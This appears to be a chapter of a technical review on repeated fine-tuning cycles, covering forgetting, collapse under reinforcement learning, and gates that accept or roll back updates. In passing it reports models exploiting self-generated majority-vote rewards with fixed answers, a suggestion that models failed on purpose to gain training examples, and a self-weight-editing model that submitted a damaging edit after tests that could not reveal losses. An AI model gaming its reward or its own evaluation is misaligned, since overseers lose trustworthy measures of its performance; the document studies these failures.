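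Two models trained with the same rank and learning rate but on different data. The first model's data repeated the same statement in two formats. The second model's data had 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After all 20 updates, the first model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts, compared with 46% for the second.

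The next experiment separated the effect of how a fact was taught from the effect of what was taught after it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the data for each stage independently. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds.

| Original fact taught with | Ten later facts taught with | Questions about the original fact answered correctly |
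|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statements | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Using varied data to teach the later facts raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 points (95% range 28.9 to 46.3), while using varied data to teach the original fact made no clear difference. An operator therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it carefully, because every later update can affect whether the model retains it.

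Retention also depended on the training method. In self-distillation with the fact in the teacher's prompt, retention was 13% when the student learned from answers the teacher had written in advance. When the student learned from its own fresh answers, retention was 27% or 31%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. This agrees with the earlier evidence for training on fresh outputs. But ordinary supervised training on the varied examples did better than both kinds of self-distillation.

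O'Neill and colleagues then tried 16 combinations of data, training method, and LoRA or full fine-tuning. One LoRA run collapsed into repetitive text. In the other 15, models that could state a new fact but not use it tended to retain less after 20 updates. They conclude that the data for later facts determines retention with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Reducing the overlap between successive adapters didn't help much. O-LoRA penalises a new adapter for responding to the same input directions as earlier ones. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 0.0076 on a scale where 1 means identical, so there was little to remove. The penalty cut it to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference over three runs to establish a benefit.

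Some forgotten facts left a trace in the model's probabilities. O'Neill and colleagues recorded how much each update raised the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact, then measured that log-probability again at the end. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact taught with repeated statements, a median of 69% of the original increase remained.

This looks like the spurious forgetting that Hou and colleagues describe. A brief refresher might restore some of these facts with less training than teaching them again, but the log-probabilities alone can't show that.

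Varied data also does not guarantee that a longer run will avoid collapse. The hundred-passage run collapsed at the same learning rate, even though it trained on both the passages and implications the model wrote itself.

### Controlling the optimiser during training

Another approach sets no limit on the weights and intervenes when training becomes unstable. Radianis's *Learn-by-Wire Training Control Governance* describes LBW-Guard, a controller that monitors training and makes limited adjustments to how AdamW runs. In LoRA tests on WikiText with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary AdamW ended with a perplexity of 660 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,885 at 0.003, so LoRA's low rank evidently did not prevent collapse. With the controller, the perplexities were 10.3 and 11.6.

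Anis Radianis is the sole author, and no independent team appears to have replicated the results. The research index that includes the paper lists no verified implementation. The *LBW Guard HF Evaluation Runner* page offers comparisons with AdamW, but is labelled a private tool based on customer notebooks. A similar controller in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026) has a public reference implementation. Radianis's headline figures measure only whether training on WikiText stayed stable, so they give no evidence about retention.

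### What a weight limit implies about behaviour

A small limit on every weight can still allow a large change in behaviour, because the changes add up. Suppose part of a network multiplies 4,000 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, by 4,000 weights and sums the results. If every weight moves up or down by 0.001 at random, the sum typically changes by about 0.06. Training tends to produce coordinated changes, and if every weight moves up by 0.001 where its input is 1 and down by 0.001 where its input is −1, the sum changes by 4.

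The cells in Liu and colleagues' experiments contain both good and ruined models. Moving from the 4-bit weights towards the more precise originals, which lie almost entirely inside the cells, improved LAMBADA perplexity from 28.5 to 26.0. But when they clipped an update that had already diverged into the cells, the model's perplexity was 2.1 million, even though every weight satisfied the limit.

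Clipping did help with less extreme updates. In all 16 converged LoRA runs with both measurements, the clipped update harmed the model's performance on general text less than the unclipped one did. The benefit ranged from about 1 to 457 points of perplexity and was largest where the damage was worst.

The bound helped much less when training updated all the weights. Without it, only 0.54% of the weights left their cells, and LAMBADA perplexity rose to 74.8. Clipping after every step kept every weight in its cell, but perplexity still rose to 71.0, so nearly all the damage came from movements within the bound. The bound had no detectable effect on learning, although with three pairs of runs the 95% range for the difference in recall ran from a five-point loss to a four-point gain.

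The operator can't reliably calculate a safe limit in advance either. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, in proportion to the Fisher information. Liu and colleagues estimated the divergence with one Fisher value per weight, as elastic weight consolidation does, and compared the estimate with the divergence they measured after random movements inside the cells. The measured divergence was 16 times larger than the estimate when the weights could move within an eighth of their range, and 383 times larger when they could move within all of it. They couldn't identify the cause from their data.

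The size of the limit is still worth tuning. Random movements within a quarter of the room raised LAMBADA perplexity by only 0.25 points, compared with 5.6 points for the full room. Trained updates can do more damage than random ones over the same distance, so the operator has to find the right limit by training with several limits and testing each model.

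## Setting the length and number of update cycles

A cycle can stay within every limit on the weights and still run too long. Lin trained Qwen2.5-7B on competitive programming problems for 200 steps. In the first 50 steps, the share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 25% to 81%. By step 200 it had fallen to nearly zero. The kind of problem and the scoring rule stayed the same throughout, so a change of task can't explain the fall. A hidden regression can't explain it either, because the model lost the skill it was training on.

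### Rise and collapse on one task

The training method was REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. At each step the model wrote 16 programs for a problem, and an automatic grader scored each program 1 if it passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. In this plain version of REINFORCE, failed programs have no direct effect, and training pushes the model equally towards every successful program, even if it already solves the problem reliably.

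Lin's explanation is that repeated updates narrow the model around patterns that happened to earn rewards, until they overwrite its broader coding ability. This is plausible, but Lin did not track the diversity of the programs in these runs. It is clearer why a collapsed model might stay collapsed, because when all 16 attempts fail, the reward provides no information about which way to update the model.

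The main experiments used ten cycles, which Lin calls campaigns, of 20 steps each. Each cycle started from the weights the previous one produced. With plain REINFORCE, the 7B model's score peaked at an average of 34.3% within a cycle and ended at 16.6%. On average, 78% of the fall came in a single step. In one short run, Gemma-3-4B went from 0% to 32.8% and back to 0% within 20 steps.

Some of this fall may come from the measurement. Lin's score for each step is the share of 16 attempts that pass on one randomly chosen problem, so the score could drop sharply when a hard problem follows an easy one, even if the model had not changed. Comparing the best step with the last exaggerates the effect. If scores varied uniformly at random between 0% and 100%, the best of 20 would average 95% and the last would average 50%. Lin smooths the scores over five steps when looking at trends, which reduces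 this problem but doesn't remove it.

Results on held-out problems conflict. On one set, the untrained 7B model solved 25.0% of the Python problems, and after five cycles of plain training it solved 12.3%. On a second set, the five-cycle models solved 41.5%. Lin warns against comparing the two sets directly, but a frozen 32B model scored about the same on both (37.7% and 34.2%). The trained model was far behind it on the first set and ahead of it on the second. The collapse in these short cycles may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

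### Stopping near the peak

Lin tested three remedies. The first, early stopping, sets the length of each cycle from the step at which the score peaked in the previous one. If the score peaked at step p, the next cycle starts from the weights saved at step p and runs for p + 3 steps, with a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 20. The rule does not shorten the current cycle when its score falls, so it works only if successive cycles peak at about the same step.

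CARE, a later version of the controller described above, acts between cycles. It compares the final score with the peak, restores the peak weights and, if the score has fallen badly, cuts the next cycle to a 10-step trial. GRPO changes the training step by subtracting the average reward of the 16 programs from each program's reward. If 12 pass, each success counts as +0.25 and each failure as −0.75. If all 16 pass, each counts as 0 and the model doesn't change.

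| Model and method | Score after ten cycles | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| 7B, CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3 | 5 |
| 7B, early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| 7B, GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| 7B, GRPO and early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |
| 3B, plain REINFORCE | 4.9% | 2.1–9.5 | 5 |
| 3B, CARE | 9.5% | 6.3–12.7 | 5 |
| 3B, early stopping | 8.2% | not given | 5 |

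The intervals for three runs look more precise than they are. Lin calculated them by bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the existing runs with replacement. With three runs, one sample in 27 (3.7%) contains only the worst run, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The same is true of the best run, so the interval is just the range from the worst run to the best. For early stopping, a conventional calculation would give an interval of roughly 4% to 40%.

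GRPO has the better evidence at 7B because it has five runs and its interval only slightly overlaps the one for plain REINFORCE. With GRPO, the final weights of each cycle tended to be a better starting point for the next, but the score still fell within each cycle, by an average of 16.5 points compared with 17.6 for plain REINFORCE. Adding early stopping to GRPO raised the score by 2.7 and 3.7 points in two of three runs, compared with GRPO alone on the same seeds. The third run was at 33% to 34% after its eighth and ninth cycles and fell to 0% in its tenth.

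Lin compared runs with the same seed and found that, at 3B, CARE beat plain training by an average of 4.6 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.9. Nearly all of that advantage came from two of the five runs. GRPO barely improved the smaller model, which reached 6.8%. The best method for one model size may therefore be a poor choice for another.

None of the 7B methods ended above the untrained model's score of 25.0% on the first held-out set, which Lin uses to judge the ten-cycle results. By that measure, the operator would have done better to skip the training. Early stopping used less compute than plain training, about 22 GPU-hours for ten cycles compared with 40.

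Old training logs are also poor predictors of what early stopping will achieve. Lin replayed the plain 7B runs under a rule that stops after three successive falls and got 34.2%, about 12 points above what early stopping achieved in practice. The two rules differ, but the replay also uses each run's highest reading, including any luck in it. An operator who wants to stop at a peak should find it by testing saved weights on a fixed set of held-out problems, then confirm it on problems not used to choose it.

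### Why KL penalties didn't help

In a separate experiment, Lin ran three cycles of 50 steps with and without a KL penalty. One version kept the penalty at 0.05, and another raised it from 0.01 to 0.03 over the three cycles. Lin labels the fixed version EWC, after elastic weight consolidation, but describes it as a KL penalty on the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty on the weights would fail.

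| Method | End of cycle 1 | Start of cycle 2 | End of cycle 2 | Start of cycle 3 | End of cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6% | 63% | 75% | 69% | 22% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 7% | 56% | 10% | 75% | 8% |
| Rising KL penalty | 0% | 63% | 6% | 63% | 0% |

Every run reached at least 94% at some point in each cycle, but eight of the nine cycles ended at 22% or lower. Lin concludes that the penalties made matters worse by anchoring each new cycle to the damaged weights from the previous one. This explanation can't apply to the first cycle, when the anchor was still the original model.

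A KL penalty will probably do little here, because the objective already favours the peak model over a collapsed one. A collapsed model earns less reward and has usually moved further from its anchor, so it scores lower with or without the penalty. The failure comes from the update steps that carry the model past the peak. A penalty of 0.05 is also weak. If that number is the penalty's weight, as is usual, a 10-point rise in the pass rate offsets the penalty on up to two nats of divergence.

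The scores are hard to trust, though. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights, yet in all five cases where a cycle ended at 10% or below, the next started at 56% or above. A model that had really lost the ability to program would not regain it between those two measurements. The single-problem scores are the most likely cause of these jumps, and they leave the case against KL penalties weak.

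Lin's experiments also do not settle whether a lower learning rate would help. The usual rate was 1e-6. A random search that also tried half and double that rate, along with different KL penalties, reached 21.7% on Python after three cycles, compared with 24.2% for plain training. On C++ it reached 22.0%, compared with 16.6%. Lin does not report results for each rate separately.

An early version of CARE cut the learning rate after every collapse, down to about 3.5e-7 by the third cycle. According to Lin, it ended up scoring well below plain training, but the table given as evidence lists 20.6% for all four methods. Another comparison in the paper favours plain training, by 24.2% to 12.1%, but the controller in that comparison changed more than the learning rate. In a separate search over learning rates and KL penalties, three ten-cycle runs averaged 20.1%, close to the result for early stopping.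 None of these experiments used a fixed lower rate with proportionally more steps, which is needed because a lower rate may only delay the collapse.

### When the model's own votes are the reward

Lin's grader ran each program, so a wrong program could not earn a reward just because the model wrote it often. Many self-improvement loops have no such test. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a loop that uses majority voting instead. The current model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that agrees with it earns a reward. The loop can improve the model as long as the majority is right more often than a single attempt.

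Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority answer from 15 attempts will be right 79% of the time, so it is a better guide than any one attempt. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be right 21% of the time, and training on it will tend to make the model worse.

Suppose a set has 60 questions of the first kind and 40 of the second. The model's accuracy starts at 52%. If training continues until the model always gives the likelier answer to each question, accuracy rises to 60% and stops there. All attempts at a question then agree, and every attempt earns a reward. The model no longer produces the right answer to the other 40 questions, so more voting cannot recover it.

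Accuracy can then fall while the reward stays perfect, because a model that answers "1" to every question gives answers that always match. Lin cites the 2025 paper as an example, in which models learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a rise and then a collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels.

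How long the gains last depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested voting over 16 attempts per question as the reward. In prolonged training, every model but one failed in some way. On science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward jumped sharply, then its performance declined. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model, stayed stable on a mathematics test, but even this model collapsed after about 200 steps when its own confidence replaced the vote as the reward.

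A sudden jump in agreement is therefore a warning that an operator can see without an answer key. The survey describes two newer methods that try to act on such signs. TTRL-Guard detects when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over, and SCRL filters out labels with too little support. These methods reduce the risk, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

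Letting the model produce the questions as well adds another difficulty. R-Zero generates tasks at the edge of the model's ability, and SeRL combines generated tasks with voting. Tasks at that edge are good practice, but votes on them are the least reliable. In the two-answer example, if the model gets a question right half the time, the majority label is also right only half the time. The questions also change from round to round, so the reward is a poor measure of progress.

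According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unclear when training without labels works, and some reported gains may come from contaminated tests. The practical safeguard is a small, fixed set of questions with known answers that the model never trains on. If accuracy on that set falls while agreement rises, the operator should end the cycle and return to the weights with the best accuracy.

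### Chaining or restarting

Going back to the peak weights is still chaining, because each cycle starts from weights that earlier cycles changed. The alternative is to retrain the original model each cycle on all the data collected so far. The data then carries gains from one cycle to the next without carrying over damage to the weights.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a large loop of this kind. In each round, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 looks for a weakness in the model and finds or generates data to correct it. The system then fine-tunes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-base from its original weights on 450,000 starting examples, the data kept from earlier rounds, and the new data. If the new data does not help, the system discards both the data and the weights trained on it.

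Restarting takes far more computing. With D starting examples and d new ones per cycle, T cycles of restarting process

T × D + d × T(T + 1)/2

examples, while chaining processes D + T × d. For 450,000 starting examples and 10,000 new ones in each of ten cycles, that is about 5 million examples compared with 550,000. Each round of Sage-Evolve-Preview took about 12 hours on 64 H200 processors.

Restarting doesn't remove every source of drift. A mistake in the stored data returns in every later cycle until someone deletes it. The stored answers also come from later versions of the model, so some may be unlikely under the original one. Training on old answers can cause more forgetting than training on answers the model has just written, as the evidence on anchoring showed. Reinforcement learning depends on fresh attempts from the current weights, so each update must build on the previous one,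 at least within a cycle.

*Sage-Evolve-Preview* does not compare restarting with chaining on the same data, so its gains don't show that restarting is better. The hundred-passage run shows that chaining can fail badly, but that run differs from this loop in almost every other respect. A fair test would collect data over several cycles, train one model on it in sequence and another on all of it at once, and compare their target gains and retention. Until someone runs that test, restarting is a reasonable choice for an operator who has the resources for it and stored data worth reusing.

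### Keeping all the data or only some of it

If every cycle restarts from the original model, the training set grows unless the operator drops old data. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of handling this growth. They had copies of Qwen2.5-7B write and run code to free storage space in a network of simulated computers. Attempts that freed space went into the training set. Each round added 4,500 examples of the agent's work and 500 replay examples of older text, and trained a new LoRA adapter on the original model.

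Through the fifth version, all three copies trained on all the data they had collected. From the sixth, one kept using all its data, one used only its three latest datasets, and one used three datasets chosen for their earlier performance. The table gives the average space freed per run, in gigabytes, in separate tests whose results were not used for training.

| Version | All data | Latest three datasets | Best three datasets |
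|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (untrained) | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 14.7 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| 11 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| 13 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 9.5 |

The model that kept all the data finished far ahead, but most of its lead came before the methods differed. At version 5, when all three models were still following the same procedure, it already freed almost twice as much space as the model that later used only the latest three datasets. Between versions 5 and 13, the all-data model gained 5.6 gigabytes and the three-dataset model gained 4.6, but the all-data model trained on about four times as much data in the last round. With only one model per method, the experiment can't show that keeping all the data works better.

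The separate tests don't support Dodgson and colleagues' description of indefinite improvement in the model with the latest three datasets, which they regard as their most important result. The model freed 14.5 gigabytes at version 8 and 14.9 at version 13, each with a margin of error of two to three gigabytes. The 18.8 gigabytes it freed at version 9 had a margin of almost 22. A sliding window kept the resources needed for each round steady and preserved most of what the model had learned, which is useful even if improvement had stopped.

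Choosing the best datasets led to a collapse in performance. Version 11 trained on datasets 8, 9 and 10 and freed 17.5 gigabytes. Version 12 trained on datasets 8, 10 and 11 and freed 9.8. Version 13 started again from the original model with the same three datasets as version 12 and freed 9.5, so an unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the drop. Replacing dataset 9 with dataset 11 roughly halved performance, even though dataset 11 came from the version that had freed the largest share of space while collecting data.

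Dodgson and colleagues suggest that strategies from different periods were incompatible, but the swap made the training data more recent. The datasets they list for the last versions also don't match either of their descriptions of how they chose the best datasets. The result is still a good reason to test a mixture of datasets as a whole, since a dataset from a high-scoring model won't necessarily train a good successor.

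On the HumanEval coding test, the three final models scored 2.0 to 3.5 points below the original's 77.6%. The difference is three to six problems out of 164, too few to establish a general loss. The change inside the sandbox was larger. By the sixth version, code from the model with all the data never worked on the first attempt, although more of its code ran successfully overall.

Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail on purpose so that they could explore during debugging. The selection method offers a simpler explanation. Every prompt and response in a successful run went into the training set, including those from debugging, so runs with early errors supplied more training examples than runs that worked straight away. An operator could check this by giving each successful run the same total weight, however many steps it took.

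### When to stop the loop

The first few cycles don't always show how many are worth running. The model that kept all its data made 63% of its total gain in its first update. The model that later used a sliding window freed slightly less space after its first update than before it, but eventually freed more than twice its original amount. Stopping at the first cycle without a gain would have missed that improvement.

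*Sage-Evolve-Preview* uses a more patient rule. It divides the change in score by the amount of new data, in units of 10,000 examples, and smooths the result:

smoothed return = 0.3 × latest return + 0.7 × previous smoothed return

The loop has reached a plateau when the smoothed return stays below 0.1 for three rounds in a row. If the smoothed return is 1.0 and later rounds bring no gain, it falls below 0.1 after seven rounds and triggers the rule after nine, which takes four and a half days at two rounds a day. A heavier weight on the latest return would react sooner, but would also end more loops because of noise.

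A model can plateau before it reaches its limit. The loop reached an average of 66.4 across eight tests of long-document reading and instruction following when it was guided only by the overall score on the target test. A version that looked for new information at each plateau reached 73.7. It first broke the score down into kinds of failure, then added harder questions, and then added related tests. Both versions had the same cap on the number of rounds and used similar amounts of new data.

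On two of the reading tests, for example, scores had stalled because 31% of the answers ran too long and were cut off. The agent traced this to new training examples that lacked the written reasoning in the original data. Adding the reasoning reduced the share of cut-off answers to 8% and raised each score by about three points. More cycles with the same kind of examples probably would not have fixed the problem.

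The improvement appeared on all eight tests, so luck is unlikely to explain it, but the 7.2-point average may overstate its size. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single loop, chosen using the same test that produced the score, and the reported error margins account for variation between repeated tests but not between repeated loops. Still, a sample of the failures is worth reading before ending a loop or starting another round.

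Continuing to update a model after the gains have stopped may also make the next skill harder to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) tested this in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, using a small artificial classification task. One model stopped at a fixed budget of total step size, and another continued to 2.4 times that amount. They scored 91.7% and 91.5% on the original task. When both then received the same corrective training, the capped model improved by 0.50 percentage points and the other by 0.44. This difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it only weakly suggests that a model can lose some of its ability to learn while its score stays flat. An operator can test for this directly by saving the model at the start and end of the plateau, giving both versions the same short lesson, and comparing how much each learns.

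## Accepting, shrinking or rolling back an update

At the end of a cycle, the operator has a model in use and a candidate to replace it. The gate decides which one to keep. A full procedure has four steps:

1. Save the current weights, the current model's answers to the test questions, and a list of the data the candidate will train on.
2. Train the candidate. It can be the last checkpoint of the cycle or one that early stopping selected.
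3. Run both models on the same questions, with the same prompts, grader and sampling settings. Some questions should measure the target skill and others the abilities to protect.
4. Accept the candidate, shrink the update and test it again, or discard it and return to the saved weights.

Shrinking applies only part of the weight change. If the current weights are W and the candidate's are W + D, the operator tests W + αD for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight moves half as far. A smaller update usually damages the protected skills less but also improves the target skill less, so the operator needs to retest both.

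### Three budgets in STABLE

STABLE adds a gate to SEAL's stream of self-edits. Hoy and Celik gave Qwen2.5-7B eight passages in a row, in 12 runs with randomly chosen passages. They used SEAL's learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the text. Before merging each LoRA update, the gate measured its effect on questions about the earlier passages. They tried three measures, each with its own budget:

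- **Exact-match loss** is the fall in the share of questions that a grading model marks as right. The budgets were 7 and 10 percentage points.
- **Added bits** measures lost confidence. Each model answers the questions, and the gate calculates the average of −log₂ p over the tokens of the model's own answers. An increase of 0.08 bits means that the typical token's probability has fallen to about 95% of its former value. The budgets were 0.08 and 0.06 bits per token.
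- **KL divergence** is averaged over the tokens of answers that the updated model writes. The budgets were 0.7 and 0.5 bits per token.

When an update exceeded its budget, the gate searched for the largest acceptable α between 0.1 and 1. It used a binary search with five tests, moving to a smaller α after each failure and a larger one after each pass. If no value passed, the gate discarded the update.

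| Measure and budget | Average change in accuracy (points) | Total KL divergence (bits per token) | Updates shrunk | Updates discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 7 points | +5.0 | 1.39 | 41 | 0 |
| Exact match, 10 points | +4.1 | 1.46 | 33 | 0 |
| Added bits, 0.08 | +2.7 | 1.35 | 50 | 0 |
| Added bits, 0.06 | +1.8 | 1.84 | 59 | 2 |
| KL divergence, 0.7 | +1.9 | 1.56 | 15 | 9 |
| KL divergence, 0.5 | −2.5 | 1.46 | 25 | 17 |

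The accuracy column shows the change from the original model to the final one, averaged over the eight passages. Hoy and Celik's headline gain of 40% is the sum of the eight changes under the 7-point exact-match budget, or an average of 5 points per passage. The last two columns are out of 84 gated updates. The first update in each run was not gated because there were no earlier passages to protect.

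The models trained with the 10-point exact-match gate and the 0.5-bit KL gate ended with the same total divergence, but the first gained 4.1 points and the second lost 2.5. KL divergence counts every change in the output probabilities, whether it makes a right answer more or less likely. The exact-match gate shrank an update until enough old answers were still right, so the changes it let through were more likely to be harmless. The KL gate could accept an update that made several answers wrong through small changes, and discard one that changed a lot of wording without making any answer wrong.

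The discarded updates explain only part of the difference. When the gate discards an update, the model doesn't learn that passage, which limits the gain but would by itself leave accuracy near its original level. If the 2.5-point fall is real, some accepted updates reduced accuracy. With 12 runs, the standard error on each final average is nearly three points, so the contrast is suggestive and the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise.

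Hoy and Celik conclude that gating reduces forgetting, but they report no run without a gate, so the table only compares gates with one another. It also shows that limiting each update does not limit the total change. Under the per-update budget of 0.5 bits, the final model was 1.46 bits from the original.

An exact-match budget also allows more lost answers later in a run. If each passage has about five questions, as in SEAL, the second update is checked on five questions about the one earlier passage. Losing one answer is then a 20-point drop, so budgets of 7 and 10 points both rule out any net loss. By the eighth update there are about 35 questions, and the same budgets allow net losses of two and three answers, respectively.

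### Judging an update by its worst anchor

All three of STABLE's measures are averages, which can hide a large change on a single input. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) proposes a gate, CABA (Certified Anchor-Based Adaptation), that checks the largest change instead. Before each update, the operator sets aside some of the new inputs as anchors and never trains on them. The gate later runs the old and new models on every anchor from earlier updates and calculates the KL divergence on each. It accepts the update only if the largest divergence is within the budget. The anchors need no answer key because the gate compares the two models' outputs.

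CABA tests 20 points along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, at α = 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and keeps the largest α that passes. This takes more tests than STABLE's binary search but is more reliable. Binary search relies on the divergence only rising as α grows. Ariq and Shahid prove that it does for a model in which only the final linear layer is trained, and note that the proof does not extend to LoRA in general. If the divergence rises and then falls, a binary search can miss a larger update that would have passed.

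The "certified" part of the name refers to a guarantee about inputs that are not anchors. It needs two assumptions. Coverage means that every protected input lies within some distance ρ of an anchor, measured in the model's internal representation. Regularity means that the divergence between the two models changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then

divergence on any protected input ≤ ε + Lρ

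where ε is the budget. With ε = 0.05 nats, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.25 nats, five times the budget that the gate enforces on its anchors. Ariq and Shahid did not estimate L or ρ, even for the small classifier in their experiment.

Random anchors cover rare inputs poorly. Suppose the protected inputs fall into 1,000 small regions, and the rarest contains one input in 1,000. To be 95% sure of having an anchor in every region, the coverage formula requires about 9,900 anchors. An operator who cares about a rare but dangerous request should therefore write anchors specifically for it. Training a language model changes its internal representation, so the operator has to store the full text of each anchor and run both the old and the updated model in full on it.

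Ariq and Shahid tested CABA on phone sensor data. They trained a linear classifier to recognise six physical activities, using data from five groups of people in turn, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Replay | 93.17% | 0.85 |
| CABA, budget of 0.05 nats | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| No updates after the first group | 84.42% | 0.00 |

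The gate eliminated about one point of forgetting but lowered final accuracy by 4.6 points. Since the final accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning already reflects forgetting, the gate did more harm than good here. A stricter budget of 0.02 nats lowered accuracy to 86.17% and gave no better protection. The result is weak evidence about language models, where ordinary fine-tuning can cause far more than one point of forgetting. But it does show that a worst-anchor rule can block a lot of harmless learning, and a single corrupted or irrelevant anchor can be enough to cause this.

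CABA checks only whether behaviour has changed, so Ariq and Shahid recommend a separate test of the new skill. They also warn that changes that are each within the budget can add up, and say the operator should track a cumulative budget against a stable reference model.

### Counting regressions in Pioneer Agent

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Fastino Labs that tests updates for both gains and damage. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of a small deployed model, groups its failures, writes training data to correct them and trains a replacement. To be accepted under the default rule, the replacement must score at least 96% on the failures and get no more than two previously correct examples wrong. The same limit on regressions also applies to the test set from the previous checkpoint.

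Like Sage-Evolve-Preview, Pioneer Agent trains every replacement from the base model, so rolling back means returning to an earlier dataset along with its weights.

The clearest example used CLINC150, a dataset of user requests labeled by intent. The deployed classifier, GLiNER2, handled 2,999 requests covering 30 intents and got 453 wrong. The agent trained a new version on 1,254 examples, including corrected failures and pairs of easily confused requests. The new version correctly classified 450 of the 453 failures (99.3%) and misclassified one of 198 requests that the old version had gotten right.

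The agent judged two of the remaining three failures worth fixing and added 17 examples aimed at them. The retrained model scored 98.5%, down from 99.3%, so the agent discarded it and kept the previous version. On 453 requests, that drop is only about four answers. Even if four answers became wrong and none became right, four changes that were each equally likely to help or hurt would all hurt one time in 16. The evidence that the 17 examples did harm is therefore weak, but discarding them was still reasonable because they could have fixed at most two failures.

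Atreja and colleagues compare the 99.3% with an original accuracy of 84.9%, but the 99.3% covers only the 453 failures, while the 84.9% covers all 2,999 requests. They also describe training on corrected failures and then testing on the full set of failures, so the score may partly reflect memorised answers. The results on the 198 previously correct requests are a better guide to damage. One of these regressed, which suggests about 13 regressions among all 2,546 previously correct requests, although the 95% range extends to about 70.

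Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed count over a percentage because even one systematic error deserves attention in a deployed product. A fixed count is stricter on larger tests. With a limit of two broken answers on 198 questions, an update that breaks 1% of right answers passes about 68% of the time, and one that breaks 3% passes about 6%. On thousands of questions, the same limit could reject a model that has not changed. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, 1.31% of its scores changed, which would be about 26 answers on 2,000 questions.

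The checks used by Atreja and colleagues allow each round to lose up to two correct answers on each test set, and the extra check goes back only one checkpoint. At two per round, a model could lose 20 correct answers on a fixed set over ten rounds without breaking the limit. The checks therefore don't guarantee that performance is non-decreasing from one round to the next, as Atreja and colleagues say they do.

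### A model that edits its own weights

In the loops described so far, an optimiser changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model write the changes itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its own weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python workspace that blocked gradients and optimisers. In each session, the model could write code to alter its weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. Its paired test gave the original and edited versions the same problems and random seeds.

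In early sessions, the model alone decided whether to submit an edit. In later sessions, the software tested each edit once on reserved problems before the model decided. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model submitted three edits and withdrew in the other five. Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%. This edit increased one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of space before reaching a conclusion.

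The gains from the edits do not add up. The other two edits gained 0.5 and 4.0 points, but the total improvement is 6.6 points, not 11.1. Fan and colleagues state in the 19 November 2026 version of the paper that each session starts from the original weights and that each submitted edit replaces the one in use. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) also says that the gains are not cumulative, and reports that it had found no independent replication by 26 November.

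In the three results, the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, as Fan and colleagues say, but the paired tests did not guarantee this. They compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit it would replace. A later edit with a real one-point gain over the original could therefore have replaced the four-point edit. A gate needs to compare the candidate with the model in use whenever the candidate did not start from that model.

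A gate needs to include questions that the current model gets right, because only those can reveal a loss. Among the smaller models, the 9B ran 18 paired tests, all on problems it already got wrong, and submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero. The 4B tested on problems it could solve, where every edited version scored zero, and it withdrew its changes at the end.

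The wording of the rule also matters. The instructions called for an edit that left accuracy "not significantly lower". A drop in accuracy is rarely statistically significant on a small test, so an operator who uses this standard can make almost any update pass by testing it on fewer questions.

### How a reasonable gate can lose ten points

Suppose an update really costs a protected skill one point, and the gate accepts any measured loss of up to two points. The test has a standard error of 1.2 points, about what 512 questions gave in the earlier medical example. The measured loss varies around one point, so

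chance of acceptance = Φ((2 − 1) / 1.2) = Φ(0.83) ≈ 80%

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the given value. The gate accepts four out of five of these updates.

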